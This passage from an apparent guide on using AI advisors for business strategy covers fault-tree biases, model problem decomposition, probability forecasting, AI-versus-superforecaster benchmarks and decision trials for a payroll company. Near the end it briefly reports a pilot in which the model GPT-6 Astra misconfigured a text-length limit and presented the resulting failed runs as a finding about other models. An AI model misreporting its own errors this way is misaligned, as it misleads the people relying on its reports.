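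In the study, 93 people saw the full tree and put 7.8% of failures under "other". Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. They should have put 46.8% under "other", because it now had to cover the removed branches, but they put only 14.0% there. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. For example, they attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% in the group that saw the full tree. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

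Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the pruned tree put 21.5% of failures under "other", but it should have been 44.1% based on the answers from mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The difference seems larger in the study's figures, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other" and the lay people about 16%. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

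How a tree divides the branches it includes can also distort judgment. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original study) reports that people thought a branch was more important when they saw it as two separate branches. An advisor that gives pricing four branches and customer service one may therefore unintentionally steer the managers towards pricing.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three proposed reasons why people overlook missing branches: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure what each branch covers, and they trust the tree's source to have included what matters. The last would be a particular problem for advisors, because clients ask for advice from people and assistants they trust.

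Telling managers that a tree may be incomplete probably won't be enough, because the car tree had an "other" branch and people still underused it. The payroll company can instead test its tree by sorting its last 100 cancellations into the branches and counting those that don't fit. If 30 restaurants left because their accountants had recommended a different product, the tree needs a branch for accountants.

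The tree for customer growth also has gaps. The company could add thousands of customers at once by buying a rival, and it could pass the leader without growing if the leader lost enough customers. Changing *a* or *c* would not reveal either possibility.

### How well AI models decompose problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) compared about 192,000 samples of reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 from people thinking aloud. The models usually began building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. Successful attempts by both models and people began by identifying the problem's relevant features and constraints. When told to follow the order of successful attempts, the strongest models became 9.7 percentage points more accurate on ill-structured problems, but weaker models became less accurate.

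A model's tree can have the same faults as a person's. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) warns that models may leave out necessary parts or add irrelevant ones. A common remedy is to have a person supply the outline and the model fill in the details. The payroll company's managers could check the top two levels of the tree in a few minutes.

Breaking a goal into good parts doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a case in which a model answered a question correctly when asked directly, but failed when it had to follow a correct set of steps, because it didn't know the intermediate facts. In another case, the model invented a date when asked directly but reached the right answer with the steps, because it had the necessary facts and only needed help putting them together.

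Skill with the parts also doesn't guarantee a good plan. In the EnterpriseBench tests, Yang and colleagues compared nine ways of running GPT-4.1 on business questions and on a simulated services firm, where the model chose the staffing, risk level and project schedule. The method that did best on easy calculations (96% correct) earned the least in the simulation, 2.9 million compared with 8.2 million for the method that earned the most.

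Breaking questions into parts has slightly improved models' forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent split each of 500 questions about future events into three to five sub-questions. GPT-5 researched and answered these, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to make the final forecast. The Brier score, the average squared forecasting error, fell from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples.

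The extra research may explain some or all of that gain. The forecasts with sub-questions drew on more searches, and the researchers ran those searches two days later than the original ones. Calibration improved, but discrimination became slightly worse, so the sub-questions seem to have made the probabilities more realistic without making the model better at telling which events would happen.

Models are worse at predicting which parts of a question will matter to their own conclusions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, write nine separate forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual points on which each pair disagreed. They also gave the model all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and asked it to name those points in advance. For Iowa State against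 Kentucky, the model suggested free-throw shooting, but the forecasts disagreed about, among other things, how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

The researchers combined up to 25 predicted points with up to 25 actual points and grouped those that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The overlap was below chance because the model's predictions tended to cover different subjects from its disagreements. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the gap by about a third. The overlap was also below chance on 15 questions about world events (39.9% against 70.9%), although the model making those predictions hadn't seen the web searches that informed the forecasts.

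Reber and colleagues counted every disagreement equally, so the model may have missed mostly minor ones. Larger models might also do better. Even so, an advisor shouldn't rely on a model's first opinion about which part matters most. For customer growth, it can change each number in the formula to see which affects the result most. For parts with no formula, such as how to approach restaurants that use the leader's software, it could write several plans independently and look for the facts on which they disagree. Reber and colleagues left open how to do this for plans, and the comparison would miss any assumption that all the plans share, such as that the leader will ignore a price cut.

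## Putting probabilities on what may happen

Some parts of an issue tree can only be forecast. Suppose the managers are considering a partnership in which accounting firms would recommend the payroll software to their restaurant clients. Nobody knows yet whether the firms will agree, but the advisor can estimate how likely it is. It should give the estimate as a number, because people interpret words like "probably" very differently.

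### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. If the advisor gives the firms a 70% chance of signing and they don't sign, the advisor may still have been right, since three in ten such things shouldn't happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

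Suppose the company's salespeople visit 100 restaurants and sign up 30 of them. Three sets of forecasts made before the visits would score as follows.

| Forecasts | Sign-ups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% for 40 restaurants, 10% for the other 60 | 24 and 6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the same 40, 0% for the other 60 | 24 and 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

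Saying 30% for every restaurant is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them did sign up, but it doesn't help a salesperson decide whom to call back. The forecasts of 60% and 10% are just as well calibrated, and they also separate the likely customers from the unlikely ones, which is called discrimination. The forecasts of 100% and 0% separate them equally well but are so overconfident that they score worse than the constant 30%.

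The middle columns come from a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973. If *b* is the base rate, meaning how often the event happened across the whole set, then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability given to a group of events and the share of them that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. For the forecasts of 60% and 10%, discrimination is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. The last term, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, is the same for every forecaster and equals the score from always stating the base rate.

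A model's Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without that constant forecast for comparison. Li, Li and Cong (2026) made the comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, using about 1,500 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Always stating the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, about 0.03 better, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the constant forecast. None of the models could search for news, so the test probably understates what an assistant with web access can do.

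Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable either. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored forecasts made the day before the election for 16 races. Alaska was still undecided, so the paper gave scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket if the Democrat won, and 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican did. These are much better than 0.19, but polls make an election easier to predict the day before. Alaska alone also changed the superforecasters' score by at least as much as the gap between them and the market.

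A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still have a poor record on the subject the client cares about. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

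### Starting from a base rate

The base rate is a good place to start, although stating it as the answer to everything is useless. The advisor finds similar past cases, counts how often the event happened, and adjusts for whatever is different about the current case.

Suppose half of all talks between software companies and accounting firms lead to a signed agreement within six months. The payroll company's talks have already reached a draft contract. If 70% of successful talks had a draft by this stage, compared with 30% of unsuccessful ones, a draft is 7/3 times as common when the firms are going to sign. Using Bayes' rule, the advisor multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 7/3, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.7. An advisor rarely has such exact figures for the evidence, but it can estimate roughly how much more often the evidence would appear if the firms were going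 to sign than if they weren't.

The harder step is deciding which past cases are similar. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked professional forecasters and AI systems whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals put the probability at 78%, partly because he had gone in 2023 and 2024, while the AI systems put it at 20%. He didn't go. On a question about youth unemployment in China, the professionals expected the usual seasonal fall after a sharp rise in July, while the AI forecasts correctly allowed for the rise to last. In both cases the professionals trusted a past pattern that no longer held. These examples show how a base rate can mislead someone who picks the wrong cases or adjusts too little, though two questions are too few to show which group forecasts better.

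Metaculus also runs its own bots with standard instructions that an advisor could use. Before giving a probability, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a "no", and one that leads to a "yes". The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes–no questions ended in "no".

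### Combining the forecasts

Three things have to happen for the partner plan to put the company on course for 12,000 customers, the leader's present size. The advisor estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The accounting firms sign within six months | 0.7 |
| Their referrals lift additions from 60 to 240 a month, if they sign | 0.4 |
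| Monthly losses stay at 2%, if both of those happen | 0.6 |

The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168, or about 17%.

The advisor might think there is an 80% chance that losses will stay at 2% under ordinary conditions, but it should be less confident after many new restaurants have signed up because their accountants told them to, especially as the company's support staff may struggle to help them. Using 0.8 instead of 0.6 would raise the answer to 22%.

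The answer is also less precise than it looks. If all three estimates are 0.1 too high, the real figure is 9%, and if all are 0.1 too low, it is 28%. "About one in six" is fairer. That figure covers only this route, and the company might reach 240 additions a month in some other way.

The managers can use the number to compare the plan with others that the advisor has estimated in the same way. They can also work out how much the plan would have to return if it succeeded. If only full success earned anything, that return would have to be about six times the plan's cost for the company to break even on average. But partial success would earn something too. If referrals only doubled additions, the company would be heading for 6,000 customers instead of 3,000.

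They can also see which probability to try to raise. Raising the chance that referrals are large enough from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase the overall chance of success to 25%, while raising the chance of signing from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase it only to 22%. They can also set dates to reconsider. If the firms sign, the chance of success rises to 24%, and if additions then reach 240 a month, it rises to 60%.

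If the company added 60 customers a month for six months and 240 a month after that, it would have about 6,800 customers after 36 months. The plan therefore falls short of the managers' target even if every step succeeds, so 17% is not the chance of overtaking the leader in three years.

According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, decision makers find it hard to know what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own. They also need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the speed of AI makes it practical to answer those further questions. The payroll company's advisor could answer them briefly:

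> This plan has roughly a one-in-six chance of putting you on course for the leader's present size, and getting there would take well over three years. I'm fairly confident the firms will sign, but much less sure their referrals can quadruple your new customers. You would learn more about that from a trial with two or three firms than from anything I can look up.

### AI forecasters against the best people

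The 17% is only as reliable as the advisor's judgment of the three steps. The best-known test of such judgment is ForecastBench, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date, come from data series. The rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more of these concern one-off events.

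The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, as of July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Tests for a difference in accuracy from the superforecasters gave *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Values that high mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it.

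Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so newer AI systems are being compared with old human forecasts. The AI systems and superforecasters also answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but admits that this method gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams forecast better, and they hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to make these points, but they are accurate. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. On November 19, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

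A more important objection for the payroll company is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price on market questions, so a system can score well by copying it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites a finding by the benchmark's managers that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that 26 of 122 forecasts were identical to those prices.

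In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) measured how much forecasters added to those prices. On ForecastBench's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus also tested Cassi and the superforecasters separately, on the grounds that other people had already singled them out, and in those tests both did significantly better than the price.

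ForecastBench also runs some models with and without the betting market's price. These models, which have fewer tools than the leading systems, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The second score is barely better than always answering 50%. No betting market covers whether accounting firms will recommend a payroll product, so the payroll company would be asking for a forecast made without a market price.

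Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval that avoids some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of bots answer the same new questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, and the bots can't see any of them. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

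100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

so a negative score means the professionals gave the event a higher probability.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, roughly what they would get by giving a 41% chance each time the professionals gave 50% to something that then happened. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reported an average of −0.26 for that summer, which is like giving 49.9% instead of 50%. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935).

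Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individuals may still have an edge. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a client who takes the middle answer from many AI assistants could do worse than one who asks a few good ones.

These results come from systems built for forecasting. Alexander estimated in November that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. On questions that resolve within a few months, though, specialized AI systems and the best human forecasters now perform too similarly to rank, and few companies could ever have hired those forecasters.

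### Picking winners on Kickstarter

ForecastBench and FutureEval ask mostly about public events. Csaszar and colleagues ran a test closer to business strategy, using 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They made the predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and registered them before anyone knew the results, so no model could have seen the outcomes in its training data.

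The models, managers and investors all received summaries of about 500 words, without the projects' names or the amounts raised so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more money. That made 870 comparisons per model, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all the projects on camera, without using any technology.

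| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| The weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster put all the projects in the right order, and guessing would average 0. With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could be luck. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001), but the gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates how useful the models are to a client, who has to choose one beforehand. But several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result wasn't a fluke. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the 19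 despite doing well on common tests of general ability, which is a reason not to choose a forecaster by its general reputation.

Ranking ventures resembles part of choosing a strategy, because managers also compare options described in words before anyone knows the results, and often need to know only which is better. If the payroll company had three written plans, a model's ranking of them would be useful.

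The tournament tested only how well people and models judge ideas, using 30 projects that others had already thought of. Csaszar and colleagues discuss critics who argue that good strategy comes from new theories about what might work, which a system trained on existing text is poorly placed to invent. The tournament doesn't test that argument. It is also a weak test of the claim that good judgment depends on unwritten experience, because the investors had the same short summaries as the models and couldn't meet the founders.

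The projects also produced results within weeks, measured by one number that everyone accepted. The forecasters had no influence on that number, and no rival was trying to reduce it. A ranking can be right even when every option is bad. The partner plan could be the best of the company's three and still have only a 17% chance of working.

### Distant outcomes

The payroll company's target is three years away. The spring FutureEval questions resolved within about five months. Some ForecastBench questions concern events ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. The AI systems are too new for anyone to have a comparable record of their three-year forecasts.

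Alexander tried two AI forecasters on long-range questions in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). After some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, he asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. Preseen, another company's system, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read the question.

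FutureSearch's system built its answer much as the payroll advisor did, from a chain of conditions that all had to hold. Hundreds of viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. The project's schedule left little time for trials and approval before 2040. People might not bother with a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The United States also doesn't routinely count colds, so there might be no way to show that the rate had halved.

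The last of these conditions is about whether anyone could prove success. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund the project cares whether people catch fewer colds, and the chance of that could be higher than 7%. A client can spot this mismatch only if the advisor gives its reasons along with the number.

The three forecasts agree closely, which is reassuring but not strong evidence that they are right. AI forecasters are usually built on the same few leading models and read many of the same sources, so they can share a mistake.

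Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which would rely on cryptographic checks of what data centers were doing. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1%, and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. People in his own movement were putting much of their money and effort into securing such a treaty. He didn't accept the forecasts, arguing that the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about how other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

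Some evidence supports him. Alexander wrote in November that top human and AI forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that in the summer they had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem during 2026. These are famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters are poorly calibrated on AI progress.

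But a treaty depends mostly on politics, which forecasters have a much better record of predicting. Alexander's argument from AI progress is a reason to doubt the 1%, but it gives little reason to think the true figure is 20%. His supporters could also accept 1–2% and keep working for a treaty if they thought one valuable enough. The difference between 1% and 2.2% would then matter, because going from one to the other more than doubles the expected benefit of their work, although it would hardly affect a Brier score.

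The payroll company's managers will be tempted to do the same if they like the partner plan. They can guard against this by agreeing on what kinds of forecast they would trust, and how low a figure would make them drop the plan, before they see the number. Anyone who then rejects the 17% should have to say which of the three steps was given too low a probability, and why.

### What the client's own action would change

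The managers mainly want to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. This calls for conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "If A happens, how likely is B?" Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought that AI systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

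Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong advice. Suppose the managers ask how often software companies grow in the year after a price cut, and the advisor finds records for 100 companies.

| | Companies that cut prices | Grew | Companies that didn't | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling companies | 40 | 12 (30%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Healthy companies | 10 | 8 (80%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
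| All companies | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |

Companies that cut their prices grew less often, 40% of the time against 60%. Yet among both struggling and healthy companies, those that cut prices grew more often. The overall figures are misleading because struggling companies are more likely to cut prices. If the struggling and healthy companies are otherwise alike, a price cut raises the chance of growth by 10 percentage points. An advisor who relied on the overall figures would recommend against it.

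The remedy is to compare companies that were in the same position beforehand, which requires identifying the other factors that affect both the choice and the result. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but not for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company already tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

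This is hard to test because the payroll company can't both cut its price and keep it the same. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, then check whether a model predicted that difference. Companies in a real market are harder to predict, but a model that can't separate cause from coincidence in a game is unlikely to do so in business.

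Forecasts can also change the events they predict. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this feedback among the unsolved problems. If the managers hear "17%" and put half as much effort into the partner plan, it becomes less likely to work. If they drop the plan, nobody will find out whether 17% was right. The advisor can reduce the confusion by stating what its forecast assumes, for example, that the company assigns two salespeople to the plan for a year.

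### Forecasts that nobody can score

Some questions never resolve because they are too vague. Before anyone can score "the accounting firms sign", the managers have to say how many firms, what counts as signing and by when. "At least three firms that each serve 100 restaurants sign a written referral agreement within six months" is specific enough. Good Judgment found in its own trials that models were poor at writing such questions, because they assumed that data existed when it didn't or left the conditions ambiguous. Newer models may do better than those described in its April 2026 article, but the managers should still check the wording themselves.

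Others never resolve because they concern something that didn't happen, such as whether the company would have grown faster under a different plan. An advisor can still test these forecasts for consistency, since probabilities have to obey certain rules whatever happens:

- The chance that the firms sign and the chance that they don't must add up to 100%.
- The chance that they sign within twelve months can't be lower than the chance that they sign within six.
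- The chance that they sign and referrals quadruple additions can't be higher than the chance that they sign.
- The chance of all three steps must equal the product of the conditional probabilities, here 17%.

If an advisor's probabilities break these rules, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can yet tell which. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the firms sign and a 40% chance that they don't. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the firms sign, and 40 cents for one worth $1 if they don't. They would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not the firms sign.

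The managers can run these checks in a few minutes by asking the questions in separate conversations, so that the assistant can't match its earlier answers. If it puts the whole plan at 35% when asked directly, but its probabilities for the separate steps still multiply to 17%, they should ask it to explain the difference. The direct answer may have left out a step, or the estimates for each step may have been too low.

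Training can make models more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model on about 52,000 forecasting questions that other models had written from news articles. The model became more accurate and better calibrated on later events, and did much better on consistency checks for long-term predictions. It seems to have learned something more general than the answers to short-term questions. This doesn't show that its long-term forecasts are accurate, because consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. An advisor that gave each of the three steps a 90% chance and the whole plan 73% would pass every check on the list, but its estimates could still be badly wrong.

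Real outcomes are a better test, and some arrive early in a long plan. The company will know in six months whether the firms signed, and soon afterwards how many restaurants they are sending. If the managers write down the advisor's probabilities for such events and score them as the results come in, after a few dozen forecasts they will have a rough record of how well the advisor predicts their own business.

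## Choosing a course of action to recommend

To decide whether to sell through accountants, the managers need to know not only the one-in-six chance but also how the plan compares with the alternatives and how much they could lose by trying it.

### Comparing the options

The managers want customers, so the advisor can start with the number of customers expected after 36 months under each option.

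The 17% leaves out the chance that the accountant plan partly succeeds. Suppose that if the firms sign, additions still have a 40% chance of quadrupling, with a 30% chance of doubling and a 30% chance of not changing. Suppose also that if losses don't stay at 2% after additions quadruple, they rise to 3%.

| Outcome of the accountant plan | Probability | Customers after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| The firms don't sign | 30% | 2,710 |
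| They sign, but additions don't change | 21% | 2,710 |
| Additions double | 21% | 4,070 |
| Additions quadruple, but losses rise to 3% | 11% | 5,780 |
| Additions quadruple and losses stay at 2% | 17% | 6,800 |
| Expected result | | 4,030 |

The main alternative is to cut the price by a fifth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader matches the cut, in which case nothing changes and the company ends up with 2,710 customers. In the other 70% of cases, additions double but losses rise to 3%, and the company ends up with 3,470. The expected result is about 3,240 customers.

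That is still better than the 2,710 from doing nothing. But 3,240 customers paying four fifths of today's price bring in only as much as 2,590 paying the full price, so the company would have less revenue than if it did nothing. An advisor that recommends a price cut should say so, because the managers asked for customers and may not have noticed that getting them this way would reduce revenue.

An expected result is also an average over many tries, but the company can launch the accountant plan only once, and there is a 51% chance that the plan adds nothing. If losing the money would close the company, the owners should refuse even a gamble with a good expected result.

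### Testing before committing

A price cut is much harder to undo than an arrangement with accountants. The cut reaches all 2,400 existing customers at once, and many of them would object if the company raised the price again. The company can stop working with accountants whenever it likes, unless it has promised them exclusive rights or a minimum term, so it should avoid promising either at first.

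A reversible option is worth more if the company learns something before it has to commit. Suppose a national launch of the accountant plan would cost the company an unrecoverable $1.5 million, and its managers value each extra customer it has after 36 months at $1,000. Once the firms have signed, the company could launch everywhere, or it could first spend $100,000 on a three-month trial in one city and launch nationally only if the trial went well.

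| If the firms sign and additions | Probability | Launch now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| don't change | 30% | −$1.50 million | −$0.10 million |
| double | 30% | −$0.14 million | −$0.10 million |
| quadruple | 40% | +$2.18 million | +$1.82 million |
| Expected result | | +$0.38 million | +$0.67 million |

If the plan works and additions quadruple, starting three months late because of the trial would leave the company with about 260 fewer customers, on average. But if the plan doesn't work, the trial saves the company from spending $1.5 million on it, which matters more. We can calculate the value of a trial the same way as the value of a clarifying question.

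A trial isn't always worth running. If the national launch cost only $200,000, it would pay for itself even if additions only doubled, so the trial could change the decision only if additions didn't change at all. Launching at once would then have an expected result of $1.68 million, compared with $1.51 million for running the trial first. A trial is also a waste of money if the managers intend to launch regardless of the result.

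The managers can check for free whether the best outcome in the table is possible by asking the accounting firms how many restaurant clients they have. Referrals that brought in 180 restaurants a month for two and a half years would total 5,400 restaurants. If the firms have fewer restaurant clients than that between them, the best outcome is impossible.

### Deciding in advance what would change the advice

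The advisor should say what trial result would change its mind. Suppose the city has 4,000 restaurants, a tenth of the country's total, and brings in a tenth of the company's new customers. The company would normally gain 18 customers there in three months. It would gain about 36 if the accountants doubled that number, and about 72 if they quadrupled it.

The advisor can set its thresholds halfway between these figures. The company should launch nationally if it gains 54 or more new customers, and drop the plan if it gains fewer than 27. If restaurants sign up independently of one another, a city where the accountants made no difference would reach 27 by chance about 3% of the time, and one where they quadrupled the number of new customers would fall short of 54 about 1% of the time.

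Without thresholds, managers can call 30 new customers promising or a failure depending on whether they like the plan. The managers should also agree on what would make the trial invalid. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which the model GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length that was too low for the models it was testing. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. Similarly, if the payroll company's referral form didn't work for the first month, the managers could learn little about accountants from a low count.

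A three-month trial would leave some questions open. The 72 new customers would have been with the company for only six weeks on average, so about two would have left if the monthly loss rate were 2%, and about three if it were 3%. That difference is too small to show which rate is right, so the company would have to keep tracking losses after a national launch. The firms that volunteer for a trial may also be keener than those that join later, and the leader may notice the trial.

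The advisor could put its recommendation like this:

> I'd run a three-month trial with accounting firms in one city before paying for a national launch. The trial will cost about $100,000 and delay a good plan by three months. I'd launch nationally if the city brings in at least 54 new customers, and drop the plan if it brings in fewer than 27. In between, a national launch would roughly break even, so I'd look for a cheaper way to do it. Even if everything works, you'll have about 6,500 customers in three years, not 12,000. If passing the leader by then matters more to you than profit, I'd look at buying a rival instead.

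### How experts rate models' recommendations

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions much like the payroll company's. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. The models answered from a single prompt, without tools, and two experts marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer "solved" the question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

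For 33 of the questions, the experts who had set them also wrote answers, which other experts marked in the same way.

| | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, the 33 questions experts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% |

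The fair comparison is on the same 33 questions, where the gap between the experts and the best model is 53 percentage points, but the study's design favors the experts. They had to rewrite each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This removed questions that models answer well, such as one asking which European country a software company should enter, where Haiku's answers met 96% of the checklist. The best model therefore scored 56.9% on questions chosen to be hard for models, and it would probably solve a larger share of the questions that executives actually ask.

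The experts who wrote the answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the markers would look for. A different expert might have scored well below 92.4%. But 74% of the time, the markers ranked the experts' answers above every model's, and that ranking doesn't depend directly on the checklists. The AI company Sovrano AI ran the study and hired the experts, so it would be good for someone else to repeat it.

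In one of the questions, a German grocery chain wants to raise its revenue by 20% and its profit margin from 6% to 7% within five years. It asks for a one-page memo recommending one of three plans: opening 300 stores in Italy, forming a joint venture there, or investing mainly in Germany while testing 40 leased stores in Italy. The model recommended the third. The two markers disagreed about how practical the memo was, scoring it 5 and 2 out of 5, but both thought its reasoning was poor. They gave it 2 and 1.5 of the 8 points on the checklist.

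The checklist called for a breakdown of spending, a comparison of labor costs with and without Italy, and a response to the political risk of cutting jobs, none of which the memo provided. That is a lot for one page, but a board would want most of it. The checklist didn't cover whether the Italian test was the right choice. According to the memo, three years of trading would show whether to expand in Italy, but the memo didn't specify what results would justify expanding, and the checklist didn't call for this.

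Older models have scored much higher on business-school cases than the newer Claude Fable 5 did on EuroExec, where it met 61.9% of the checklist. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents BusinessCaseBench, a test of 615 questions from 238 teaching cases. An AI judge marked three models' answers against the instructors' solutions. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of what the instructors asked for, GPT-5.4 87.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash 81.6%.

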